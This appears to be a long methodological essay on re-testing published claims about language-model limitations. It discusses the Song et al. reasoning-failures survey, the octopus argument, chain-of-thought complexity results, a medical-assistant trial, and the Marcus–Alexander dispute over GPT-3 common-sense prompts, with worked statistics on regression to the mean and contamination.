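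The data did not confirm the hypothesis that negative papers test models further from the frontier than positive papers do. After adjustment for field, year and journal, the models in negative papers were 0.29 ECI points closer to the frontier, with an uncertainty range from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away. In a simpler version of the analysis, they were 0.77 points closer.

The choice of model may still matter despite this result. The papers use different tasks, and researchers with access to stronger models may well choose harder ones, which would hide an effect. Positive results from weak models are also just as out of date as negative ones. But negative results cannot be dismissed as a group for coming from the oldest models, because in this collection they do not.

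The three audits measured which models researchers tested and how the researchers worded their conclusions. None of the audits reran any experiments, so they don't show whether a current model would pass. As Gringras and Salahshoor write, "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." A failure seen in GPT-3.5 may have disappeared long ago, or it may occur in every model released since.

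### A survey of reasoning failures and its readers

A survey can bring many old findings to a wide audience at once. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) collected hundreds of studies of reasoning mistakes. They conclude in the abstract that "significant reasoning failures persist", even in seemingly simple situations. They ran no new tests, so their evidence is as old as the studies they cite. Their appendix gives examples of each kind of failure, and the table shows a selection.

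| What the model failed to do | Model tested | Year of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Realise that someone can see popcorn through a transparent bag labelled "chocolate" | GPT-3.5 | 2023 |
| Name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, after correctly naming her as Tom Cruise's mother | GPT-4 | 2023 |
| Work out what one person thinks a second thinks a third thinks | GPT-4 | 2023 |
| Notice that a skater in a photograph is on a wooden floor, not on ice | BLIP-2 | 2023 |
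| Switch to a new rule for sorting cards after being told of errors | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2024 |
| Read a clock showing 5:45 | GPT-4 Turbo | 2024 |
| Count shapes and spot overlaps in simple drawings | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Claude 3 Sonnet and 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 |
| Choose the normal thing to do at a scenic viewpoint | o3-mini | 2025 |

The survey appeared in February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in the table, o3-mini, was then a year old, and most of the others were two or three. Other examples in the appendix identify the model only as "Claude" or "Gemini", without a version. Some identify it only as "LLM", including one in which the model miscounts the letter "a" in a sequence of nine letters. Readers cannot tell how old those failures are without looking up the original studies.

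The table alone does not fairly represent the survey by Song and colleagues. They also cite studies in which reasoning models such as o1 and o3-mini did badly at physics problems, and others that found errors in counting and logic puzzles. In another appendix, they acknowledge that evaluations "predominantly address traditional LLMs", meaning models that answer without first writing out intermediate steps. They call for research on whether reasoning models still make the same mistakes, and for a permanent collection of known failures on which researchers would regularly test the latest models.

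They also argue that some failures should outlast the models in which researchers found them. They call a failure "fundamental" if it comes from the way language models are built or trained. The Tom Cruise example is a case of the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" cannot supply "B is A". The studies they cite trace this to training a model only to predict what comes next, and one found that BERT, which learns from the words on both sides of a gap, is not affected. If this explanation is correct, later models trained in the same way should have the problem too, and the age of the GPT-4 result matters less. But an experiment on GPT-4 cannot confirm this prediction about later models.

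Much of this detail disappeared when the survey reached a wider public. In his newsletter post *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, Marcus writes that the survey shows major problems in "the latest deep learning systems", even those sold as reasoning systems. The studies of o1 and o3-mini give this claim some support, but he names no model that was tested and does not mention that most of the evidence concerns an older kind of model. He also writes that the problems were "everywhere they looked", which is unsurprising because the survey was a search for studies in which models had failed. Such a collection can show that many kinds of failure have occurred, but not how common they are or whether they are becoming rarer.

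Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'* reported the survey as a finding about "modern" language models and the limits of their architecture. It names ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but not the versions in which any of the failures were found. The article also makes a narrow statement look broad by using an ellipsis to join the abstract's sentence about persistent failures to one that gives "an inability of holistic planning and in-depth thinking" as the cause. In the survey, the second sentence comes from a passage about a single kind of failure, in which a model has learned two facts but does not combine them. The article omits the next sentence of that passage, which reports that writing out intermediate steps helps.

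The phrase in the headline comes from Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute, who did not work on the survey. Peiyang Song, who worked on it, was more measured, telling Live Science that progress had been extraordinary and that "scaling alone is unlikely to resolve all reasoning failures". Scaling may therefore still resolve some of them, and other changes to the models may resolve more.

The failures in the survey may still occur in current models. The popcorn example comes from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. GPT-3.5 gave a 95% probability to the wrong answer, that the person looking at the transparent bag believes it is full of chocolate. Song and colleagues report that GPT-4o and o1-mini can solve many standard tests of this ability, which GPT-3 mostly failed, but that small changes to the stories still cause errors. The transparent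 bag is such a change, since the standard story uses a bag that nobody can see into, so those models might also fail the popcorn example. They are now more than two years old, and someone would have to give the story to a current model to find out whether the failure still occurs.

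## Working out what the original claim says

A published sentence often contains several claims, so one has to identify them before re-testing any. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) asked GPT-2 to continue the words "Three plus five equals". They concluded that GPT-2 could not yet do this sum, and argued that the same was true of "any pure LM", meaning a system that has learned only by predicting text. Their sentence combines an experimental result, a judgment about what GPT-2 can do, and a prediction about every other model of the same type, including those not yet built.

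The first step of a re-test is to rewrite the claim so that it names the model, date, task, conditions and rate. For the experiment, this gives:

> In December 2019, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 completed "Three plus five equals" with the right number in 0 of 5 runs. The runs took place on a public demonstration website, and the prompt included no examples.

Four of the five runs gave seven, six, ten and five. In the other, GPT-2 turned the phrase into a line of dialogue and gave no number, which is a reasonable way to continue a story.

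The rewritten claim is much weaker than the original. If GPT-2 had a chance p of answering correctly on each run, the chance of five failures in a row was (1 − p)⁵. That is 33% if p is 0.2, and still about 5% if p is 0.45. So the five runs show that GPT-2 was unreliable on this prompt, but not that it could not add three and five.

Before running anything, the tester should also write down what result would count against the claim, because a re-test can't settle a claim that no result could count against. For "any pure LM", that result would be a later model, trained only to predict text, correctly adding small numbers that the tester has made up.

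### Five kinds of claim

GPT-2's five continuations are an observation about one model, which stays true whatever later models do.

Claude Fable 5.2's 26% error rate on Humanity's Last Exam, with tools, measures how often the model fails on one kind of question. A newer model's error rate on the same questions is comparable if it was measured under the same conditions.

A claim that "any pure LM" cannot do a task is about the whole class of models. It usually covers future models, and a single pure LM that can do the task refutes it.

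Other claims offer an explanation for a model's failures. Bender and Koller cite a 2019 study by Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen of how BERT decides whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and his colleagues suspected that BERT relied on shared words. "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge", but a system that only checks for overlap would accept it. They built a test on which this shortcut gives wrong answers, and BERT scored well below chance, making the error their explanation predicted. GSM-Symbolic, which introduced a mathematics test of the same name, interprets its results as evidence that models only match patterns. That explanation needs a similarly specific prediction before a re-test can count for or against it. A higher score alone isn't enough, because a model might have learned better patterns. Marcus relied on a related distinction,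 between examples and general phenomena, when he replied to the re-test of his prompts.

Finally, an argument in principle derives a limit from premises about how models learn or compute, without testing any model. Bender and Koller's main argument is an example.

### Form, meaning and the octopus

Bender and Koller define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

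M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people use expressions to get across. M contains the pairs that match an expression with its intent, and understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. A model that learns only by predicting text receives examples from E but none from I. Bender and Koller conclude that such a model cannot learn M, however much text it receives.

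Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus has no idea what a coconut is, but it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say about similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus would fail here, because useful advice requires a connection between the words and real sticks and bears.

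The core of the argument implies less about behaviour than the story suggests. It implies that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. But Bowman, who finds the argument convincing under some definitions of meaning, points out that it implies nothing by itself about tasks done entirely in text. Under Bender and Koller's definition, a translation program works without meaning even if it contains a detailed model of the world built from text alone.

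Bender and Koller go beyond this core claim and predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and tries to tell it from a person. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, likewise takes them to mean that complicated questions would necessarily expose the octopus. The prediction depends on a further premise. They argue that a system without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, because people constantly say new things about a changing world. If a model can instead learn regularities from text that carry over to new situations, it could give A good advice without meeting their definition of understanding.

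That part is testable, and Bender and Koller tested it on GPT-2. One of the model's five continuations advised punching the bear and running to the store. They judged all five useless and attributed this to GPT-2 not knowing what the words mean. Good advice from a later text-only model would count against the prediction, but not against the argument about M. Their discussion of translation shows why. They write that if programs that had never seen a translated sentence became as accurate as programs trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they would infer from it that accurate translation does not require understanding.

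It is also unclear which current systems the argument covers. Bender and Koller exempt models that learn from text paired with something else, such as photographs. They also concede that the tests programmers include with their code, which list inputs and expected outputs, could give a model equipped to use them part of the missing connection to meaning. Instruction-tuned models have learned from people's rankings as well as from text, so a chatbot's success does not clearly refute the argument.

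Some researchers have challenged the premises instead. In another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, a model learns from text and from photographs, with nothing linking the two, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023) calls this thought experiment misleading, reporting that separately trained language and vision models arrange their internal representations in similar ways. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), researchers can map a language model's representations of words onto a vision model's representations of images, and so find the right visual concept from the text alone. Whether this amounts to meaning is a philosophical question that a benchmark score would not settle. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025)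 observes that the octopus argument is most persuasive if causal or informational contact with the world is the only way to represent it. If a matching structure can be enough, text may provide some meaning. Bender and Koller could reply that whoever builds the map supplies the missing connection.

### What a model can compute in one pass

Mathematical proofs, with their exactly stated premises, also support some limitation claims. Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes each token through a fixed number of layers, called the model's depth. A model that answers immediately has only those layers to compute the first token of its answer, however long the question is.

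A person given five cups in a row and a list of instructions for rearranging them would find the final order by following the instructions one at a time, so a longer list takes more steps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) analyses an abstract version of this puzzle. If a standard but unproved assumption in computer science is correct, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the puzzle for lists of every length when it has to answer immediately.

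The reason is that in one pass, such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth whose size grows only moderately with the input. Computer scientists believe the cup puzzle is outside this class. *Let Me Think!* (2025) draws the same conclusion about deciding whether any path connects two points in a network.

Written-out reasoning removes the premise that the model answers in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write f for the function that picks the next token, and describe a model that has written k tokens after the input x as follows:

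f⁰(x) = x

fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x))

The dot means adding the new token to the end of the text, so each step starts from everything written so far. In the cup puzzle, the model can write down the order of the cups after each instruction, and the next order then depends only on the last one and the new instruction. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out what a model can do with different amounts of writing for an input of n tokens. The middle column of the table ignores constant factors.

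| Written steps | Steps if n = 1,000 | What a transformer of fixed depth can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| log n | about 10 | Little more; it still cannot decide whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| n | 1,000 | Keep track of anything with a fixed number of states, such as the order of five cups |
| n² | 1,000,000 | Decide whether such a path exists |
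| Any fixed power of n | varies | Exactly the problems in P, those a conventional computer can solve in a number of steps that is also a fixed power of n |

The "cannot" entries depend on unproved assumptions, although few computer scientists doubt them. The "can" entries mean that suitable parameters exist for a slightly idealised transformer. Training may not produce those parameters, and writing out a million steps would take a lot of computation.

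The limit also concerns inputs of unlimited length, so a real model may solve short puzzles in one pass. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that widening the layers would not remove the limit unless the width grew impractically fast. Adding layers is much more effective, because the depth needed for the network problem grows only with the logarithm of the input length. At that rate, doubling the number of layers would roughly square the length of input a model could handle. A later model with more layers could therefore pass a test that an older model failed, even with its reasoning mode off, without contradicting the theorem.

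The theorem has held up better than the observations published with it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an overview from August 2026, still places transformers without written-out reasoning inside TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal also wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT and GPT-4 could not solve reasoning problems of this sort, but that was an observation about two products of that year. A test of what a current model can do with such problems should turn its reasoning mode on, while a study of the one-pass limit has to prevent written steps, as the LessWrong test of GPT-6 Astra did.

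### LeCun's table and what a success proves

In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun* (2022), LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described a limitation that he thought applied to all models trained on text and that is simple to test. If you put an object on a table and push the table, everyone knows that the object moves too, but he believed that no text in the world explains this. He concluded that a machine trained on text would never learn it, however powerful it was, even "your GPT 5000".

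LeCun was right that people rarely state such things, but his prediction does not follow from that alone. It also requires that a model cannot infer them from what people do write. Even if nobody had ever written the rule down, a model might infer it from stories about trays, trains and spilled drinks.

A text-only model that correctly answered many new versions of the question would refute the prediction. In some versions the object should stay where it is, such as a lamp hanging above the table, so that a model can't pass by always answering that the object moves. The versions must be new because the interview transcript, which contains both the question and the answer, is on the web. A model also trained on images or video would not be a fair test, since LeCun expected video to teach machines this kind of common sense. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation in the journal Dædalus,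 he acknowledged being surprised by how well simple prediction works for text. He was talking about text prediction in general, so the remark doesn't settle whether his claim about the table is true.

If each question has two possible answers, a model that guesses will get ten in a row right only about once in 1,024 attempts, so ten correct answers to fresh questions are strong evidence against a claim that models "never" succeed. Ten failures would be much weaker evidence for that claim, because the prompt may have been poor. When GPT-2 was tested on LAMBADA, for example, nothing in the prompt indicated that the next word had to end the sentence. Failures across several good prompts, with the reasoning mode on, would support "this model cannot", but no number of failures could show that every future model will fail.

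"Not reliably" is a different claim, and a few successes do not refute it. A model that gets 5% of such questions wrong still has a 36% chance of answering 20 in a row correctly. A tester needs 59 correct answers in a row to rule out an error rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, and 299 to rule out a rate of 1% or more. If the model makes any mistakes, the tester needs more questions. The tester also has to decide beforehand what error rate counts as reliable, which depends on how the model will be used.

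### When the finding is about people

Some reported limitations concern what happens when people use a model. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants read medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and had to name conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each consulted one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a web search.

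The models did well at naming conditions when the researchers gave them the whole scenario directly. Much of that performance disappeared in conversation.

| How often the model named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants then lost about half of what remained. In each of the three groups, fewer than 34.5% of final answers included a relevant condition. The control group did better, and chose the right course of action about as often as the people with a model.

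Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and that information came up later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and the paper appeared in February 2026. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* reports an objection by Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, that the three models were out of date. This is a good objection to treating the scores as current, but a weaker one to the finding about conversation. GPT-4o already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when it had all the facts, so better medical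 knowledge could raise that score by only about five percentage points, and the losses in conversation were far larger.

Ehud Reiter, in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting* (2026), uses the trial to separate results that date quickly from results that last. He sees little value in knowing which of three obsolete models did best. He is much more interested in the problem they shared, getting accurate information from patients, which family doctors tell him is often the hardest part of diagnosis. A new model does not change which symptoms patients think to mention, but it might ask better questions or give clearer advice. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether gains on medical tests will carry over to real users.

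Testing whether the finding about people still holds requires new participants as well as a new model. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. Their results also did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. Giving the ten scenarios directly to a 2026 model would update the 94.7% figure but leave the finding about people untested.

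### How soon to check again

One paper can contain claims that need checking at different times, so Iacono recommends updating individual claims rather than whole papers. His scheme has a separate category for product behaviour, such as refusals, speed and cost, which can change when a company alters the product's settings or sends requests to a different model. The table combines his types with the kinds of claim described above and includes a row on arguments in principle, which his scheme does not cover.

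| Kind of claim | What a re-test can settle | When to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Observation about one model | Whether the same version gives the same result again | Only if someone cites it as evidence about current models |
| Failure rate on a kind of question | The rate for a newer model under stated conditions | After a major new model or a change in tools or settings |
| Class-level "cannot" | Repeated success on fresh cases refutes it; no test can confirm it for future models | After every major new model |
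| Explanation | Whether the errors it predicts still occur | When scores rise sharply or training methods change, starting with typical failures |
| Argument in principle | Its predictions about behaviour, but not its definitions or proofs | When new systems no longer fit its premises |
| Behaviour of a product | What the product does now, with its current settings | Whenever the company changes the product or its rules |
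| Finding about people using a system | Whether the effect occurs with new participants and a newer system | Less often, but sooner if the system starts to interact with people differently |

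## Choosing the test questions: the GPT-2 and GPT-3 common-sense prompts

A re-test that uses only questions an older model got wrong can show improvement but never deterioration. Such questions seem a natural choice because the limitation claim was about them, and Scott Alexander used them in 2022 when he re-tested prompts that Gary Marcus had published as failures of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Marcus and his co-author Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, replied that this method could not detect deterioration. They were right, and they published enough of their own results for us to estimate how much difference the method made.

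### The prompts and their first results

Marcus's January 2020 essay in The Gradient included successes as well as failures. GPT-2 gave suitable languages for people who grew up in Athens, Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai. It did worse on five less obvious places, giving the right language only for the Spanish city of Figueres. Marcus also reported a score of about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark he had presented the month before.

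That August, *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), an article in MIT Technology Review, presented six failures of the new GPT-3. In one, a thirsty person drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and GPT-3 continues the story with "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3's solution is to saw the door in half. Rewording sometimes helped. When Marcus and Davis posed the juice problem as a multiple-choice question, GPT-3 correctly answered that the mixture was safe. But nobody could know in advance which wording would work, so they concluded that GPT-3 was "not a reliable interpreter of the world".

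The six failures came from a larger set, which Marcus and Davis published in full as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). It lists 157 tests, which they graded as 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. The tests used only about 80 different prompts, because they tried almost every prompt at two temperatures. At temperature 0, GPT-3 always picks the most probable next token, and at 0.7 it picks partly at random.

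These prompts are not a fair sample of common-sense questions. Marcus and Davis wrote them to be difficult and first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped every prompt that the game handled reasonably and kept no record of how many they dropped. They therefore called their totals "essentially meaningless" and firmly discouraged researchers from using the prompts to measure progress.

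People on both sides later forgot this warning. In *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, Marcus recalls that the 2020 experiments found GPT-3's misunderstandings to be "common and ludicrous". The published answers show that the misunderstandings were ludicrous, but they can't show that they were common, because nobody knows how many easier prompts the screening removed.

### Two re-tests in June 2022

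In his post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander ran nine of the GPT-2 failures and all six from the Technology Review article on a newer version of GPT-3. Of the nine, he counted five as clearly right, two as wrong and two as debatable. One of the debatable answers was that your foot "will tend to bleed" if you drop an anvil on it. Of the six, he counted four as right and one as wrong. He gave half a mark for the sixth, in which a lawyer with stained trousers decides to wear a bathing suit to court. The new model's answer kept to this premise but included a warning that this would not normally be appropriate.

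Davis and Marcus soon reran their whole set. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) gives the results for 80 prompts, each run once at temperature 0.7 on the text-davinci-002 version. The success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%.

| Who ran the test | Model | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus and Davis, August 2020 | GPT-3 | 157 runs of about 80 prompts | 71 successes, 70 failures, 16 flawed |
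| Alexander, June 2022 | Newer GPT-3 | 9 GPT-2 failures | 5 to 7 right |
| Alexander, June 2022 | Newer GPT-3 | 6 GPT-3 failures | 4.5 right |
| Davis and Marcus, June 2022 | Newer GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 80 prompts | 40 successes, 32 failures, 8 flawed |
| A reader of Alexander's post, 2023 | GPT-4 | Alexander's 15 prompts | 15 right |

Some answers had got worse. One prompt reads, "There are six frogs on a log. Two leave, but three join." GPT-3 gave the correct total of seven in 2020, but the newer version answered five. In another prompt, a hotel keeper tells a traveller that if they reach Gloucester, they have gone too far. The traveller then walks into Gloucester. In both 2020 runs, GPT-3 had the traveller realise the mistake, which Marcus and Davis considered one of its more impressive successes. In 2022, the newer version advised continuing north, away from the destination.

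Davis and Marcus also saw improvements that their grades did not reflect. The newer model gave fewer bizarre answers and stayed on the subject, and its mistakes were subtler. They failed any answer with even one clear error, however sensible the rest was.

No one seems to have published a run of all 80 prompts on a model from 2025 or 2026. In July 2025 a commenter on Alexander's blog reported that current models handled the GPT-2 examples perfectly, but posted only one answer, to the prompt "Every person in the town of Springfield loves Susan. Peter lives in Springfield. Therefore". In one run, GPT-2's continuation was that Peter did not know Susan was a ghost. The 2025 model's answer was that Peter loves Susan.

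### Why old failures seem to disappear

A model that picks its words partly at random will fail some questions by bad luck. If a tester reruns only the failed questions, the model will answer some of them correctly even if it hasn't changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, the tendency for results chosen because they were unusually low to be followed by results closer to the average.

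The share of failures that disappear on a retest depends on how much the model's chance of success varies from question to question. Suppose that GPT-3 had a 45% chance of success on every question, in both 2020 and 2022. The questions it failed in 2020 would be no harder than the others, so it would answer about 45% of them correctly in 2022. A retest of only those questions would show a rise from 0% to about 45%, even though the model had not improved.

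Now suppose that GPT-3 had a 90% chance on half of the questions and no chance on the other half. The average is still 45%. Out of 100 questions, it would fail all 50 of the impossible ones and, on average, 5 of the others. Only those 5 could pass on a second run:

(5 × 0.9) ÷ 55 ≈ 8%

Both results follow from one formula. If m is the model's average chance of success and v is the variance of that chance from question to question, then

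share of failures that pass next time = m − v ÷ (1 − m)

The variance is 0 in the first example and 0.2025 in the second. The share cannot exceed m, so this effect is small for a model that almost always fails and large for one that succeeds about half the time.

Re-testing only the old successes would instead make an unchanged model seem worse. In the first example, it would fail 55% of them the second time. If the tester runs both groups, the two effects cancel out. In 100 questions of the first kind, about 25 answers would change from wrong to right and about 25 from right to wrong. In 100 of the second kind, between four and five would change in each direction. If the model has really improved, more answers will change from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

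Davis and Marcus included the old successes, so their comparison does not have this bias. But the change they found is too small to mean much. Treating the tests as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 157 + 0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 80) ≈ 0.069

or about 7 percentage points. The 95% range for the change therefore runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 18. The calculation is rough, because both years used the same prompts and most appear twice in the 2020 total. Still, a change from 45% to 50% is consistent with no progress, and also with a good deal of it.

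### What the published grades show

The formula depends on how much GPT-3's chance of success varied between questions, and the 2020 grades give some idea of this. In the first 67 cases on the list where Marcus and Davis ran a prompt at both settings, the two answers got different grades 33 times. In 20 of those, one answer was a success and the other a failure.

At temperature 0.7, GPT-3 failed 37 of the 67 prompts, and it got 17 of those 37 (46%) right at temperature 0. Someone who collected the failures at 0.7 and retried them at 0 would have found almost half of them fixed, even though the model and the month were the same. The effect was smaller in the other direction. Of the 22 prompts GPT-3 failed at temperature 0, it got only 3 (14%) right at 0.7. Part of the difference comes from the settings themselves, so these percentages do not measure luck alone.

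Two of Alexander's four clear successes are poor evidence that the newer model could do something that GPT-3 could not. The newer model sensibly proposed taking the legs off the dining table. It also finished a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, which GPT-3 had ended in 2020 with a digression about cremation. But GPT-3 had also passed both prompts that year, each at the setting that the Technology Review article did not show.

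If each of Alexander's six GPT-3 failures had a 45% chance of passing without any improvement, at least four would pass about 26% of the time. With an 8% chance each, at least four would pass less than once in a thousand attempts. So these six prompts could be strong evidence of improvement or almost none, depending on how much the answers varied, and Alexander collected too few answers to tell. Davis and Marcus also ran the six prompts, one with slightly different wording, and graded three as successes, one as flawed and two as failures.

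His GPT-2 result is much stronger. If GPT-2 did about as well on these prompts as on Marcus's pilot benchmark, at most 20.6% of its failures should have passed by luck. The chance of five or more of the nine passing would then be about 2%. Marcus did not dispute the improvement over GPT-2, but he doubted that the newer version of GPT-3 was better than the original.

Even there, the grades suggest more progress than the rise from 45% to 50% does. The 2020 total combines runs at two settings, which gave very different results. In the same 67 cases, GPT-3 succeeded 41 times (61%) at temperature 0 and only 19 times (28%) at 0.7. In 2022 the newer model succeeded on 31 of the 66 corresponding prompts (47%), which is 14 points below the first figure and 19 above the second. The comparison with the 0.7 runs is fairer because the 2022 run used the same temperature, and chance alone would rarely produce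 a rise that large. Some of the rise may still come from other settings, since the 2020 runs at 0.7 also penalised repeated words, which could have pushed GPT-3 off the subject.

Newer models also get some questions wrong that older ones got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. It counts a regression when the original model agreed with the human judgment and its replacement does not. In one set-up, the regression rate was 6.7% for the change from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, and 21.8% for the reverse. The newer model was clearly better overall, but a test made up only of Llama 3's mistakes would have missed its regressions.

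Taking a single answer per question is also a poor way to detect where a model's answers have changed. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a paper on switching between versions of commercial models, describes an earlier study in which testers who did this missed 42% of the questions on which the model had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those on which it had not.

### Whether the models had seen the questions

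Contamination is a particular risk with famous failures. A developer may accidentally collect web pages that discuss the prompt, or deliberately add examples to correct a known failure. Marcus raised the second possibility in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, his 2022 reply to Alexander. He had no direct evidence of it, and pointed out that OpenAI kept its training data secret.

Another critic had gone further that March. He noticed that GPT-3 now gave sensible answers to questions it had answered badly in January, and that some evasive answers became clear overnight. He suspected the contractors who had helped train InstructGPT were correcting individual answers by hand. OpenAI denied that anyone edited the model's answers, and the critic later said he had been mistaken. Random variation can explain the overnight changes. When someone else repeatedly asked GPT-3 whether to start a campfire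 with a match or a bat, it usually chose the match but once said either would work.

The prompts by Marcus and Davis provide better evidence on whether the newer model had memorised answers. By June 2022 they had been online for almost two years, often with comments explaining the right answer, and the model still succeeded on only half. Four of the prompts ask what an astronaut on the Moon would see during an eclipse. The 2020 comments explain the answers to all four, but the model got them all wrong. Either the page with those comments was not in the training data or the model had learned little from it. In both cases, memorised answers are unlikely to explain much of the improvement up to 2022.

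Reading about a failure may also not help a model. Marcus's essay prints GPT-2's wrong answers, so a model that memorised the page would repeat them. Training on corrected answers would be more effective, but nobody has shown that OpenAI did this for these prompts. Alexander reports that he checked for such training by trying a similar example alongside each GPT-2 prompt, and found no sign of it. He did not print those examples, so readers can't check them.

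The problem is greater for later models. Alexander's post put the prompts online alongside good answers marked with ticks, and many people discussed them. GPT-4's perfect score in 2023 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Someone reworded two of the prompts for GPT-4 and got equally good answers, but two questions are too few to be conclusive.

### A set of questions that avoids both problems

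A better re-test would combine four groups of questions. The examples in the table show how this might work for the GPT-3 prompts.

| Group | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Old failures in their original wording | The lawyer with the bathing suit | Check whether the published failure still occurs |
| Old successes in their original wording | The six frogs, of which two leave and three join | Detect deterioration and estimate the effect of chance |
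| Close variants of both | Nine crates on a lorry, of which four fall off before a worker loads two more | Detect memorised answers |
| New, unpublished questions of the same kind | A counting story written for the re-test | Check whether the ability extends beyond the published cases |

Comparing the groups helps distinguish between explanations, because each predicts different results. If the newer model passes many old failures but loses about as many old successes, chance could explain the changes. If it does well on the original wording and badly on the variants, it has probably memorised answers. If it improves on all four groups, it has most likely become better at this kind of question.

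Variants can differ in difficulty from the originals, so a gap in scores does not by itself prove memorisation. If the old model is still available, the tester should run it on the same questions. If a newer model gets 95% of the originals and 80% of the variants, and the old model gets 50% and 35%, both gaps are 15 points, so the variants are probably just harder. If the old model instead gets 50% of each, the newer model's gap is much stronger evidence of memorisation. The old model's scores should come from new runs, because its published failures were selected for being wrong, and some were wrong only by chance.

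The tester should write the new questions before seeing any answers, make sure that each has one defensible answer, and keep them all. Removing questions that a similar model gets right, as Marcus and Davis did with AI Dungeon, would repeat the original problem in a worse form, because nobody could tell what set of questions the final percentage described.

Every question also needs several runs. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out that a prompt with no failures in a few runs may still have a real chance of failing.

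Finally, someone with no stake in the result should grade the answers, preferably without knowing which model produced them. Alexander gave the bathing-suit answer half a mark, but Davis and Marcus failed a very similar answer, partly because it added that a court might allow a bathing suit in hot weather. With only six questions, half a mark changes the score by about eight percentage points.

### Specific prompts and general weaknesses

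Marcus cared less about his old prompts than about "the replicability of the general phenomena", meaning models' lack of a working picture of the physical and social world. In 2022 he offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of new failures within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he also expected them to succeed, so the bet would not have tested their disagreement.

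Alexander answered that none of Marcus's examples revealed the missing ability, since a later model soon answered each one correctly. He accepted that Marcus might still be right about the ability itself. But he saw no sharp line between matching patterns and understanding, and expected larger models to move gradually from one to the other.

The same argument came up again over image generators. In June 2022 Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor that by June 2025 an image generator would correctly draw at least three of five detailed scenes, such as a llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) reports that GPT-4o produced all five and that Gwern, the agreed judge, declared him the winner.

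Alexander's bet with Vitor was better designed than his re-test of GPT-3, because they fixed the prompts and the rules in advance. The bet also showed why an independent grader is useful. In September 2022 Alexander announced that Google's Imagen already had three scenes right, but a team of professional data labellers accepted only one.

The pass mark was generous, though. A scene counted if one image out of ten was correct, so a model with a 20% chance of getting each image right would pass a scene 89% of the time. GPT-4o's result did not depend on this, since Alexander reports that it got every scene right on the first try. But the test had only five scenes, and they had been public for three years.

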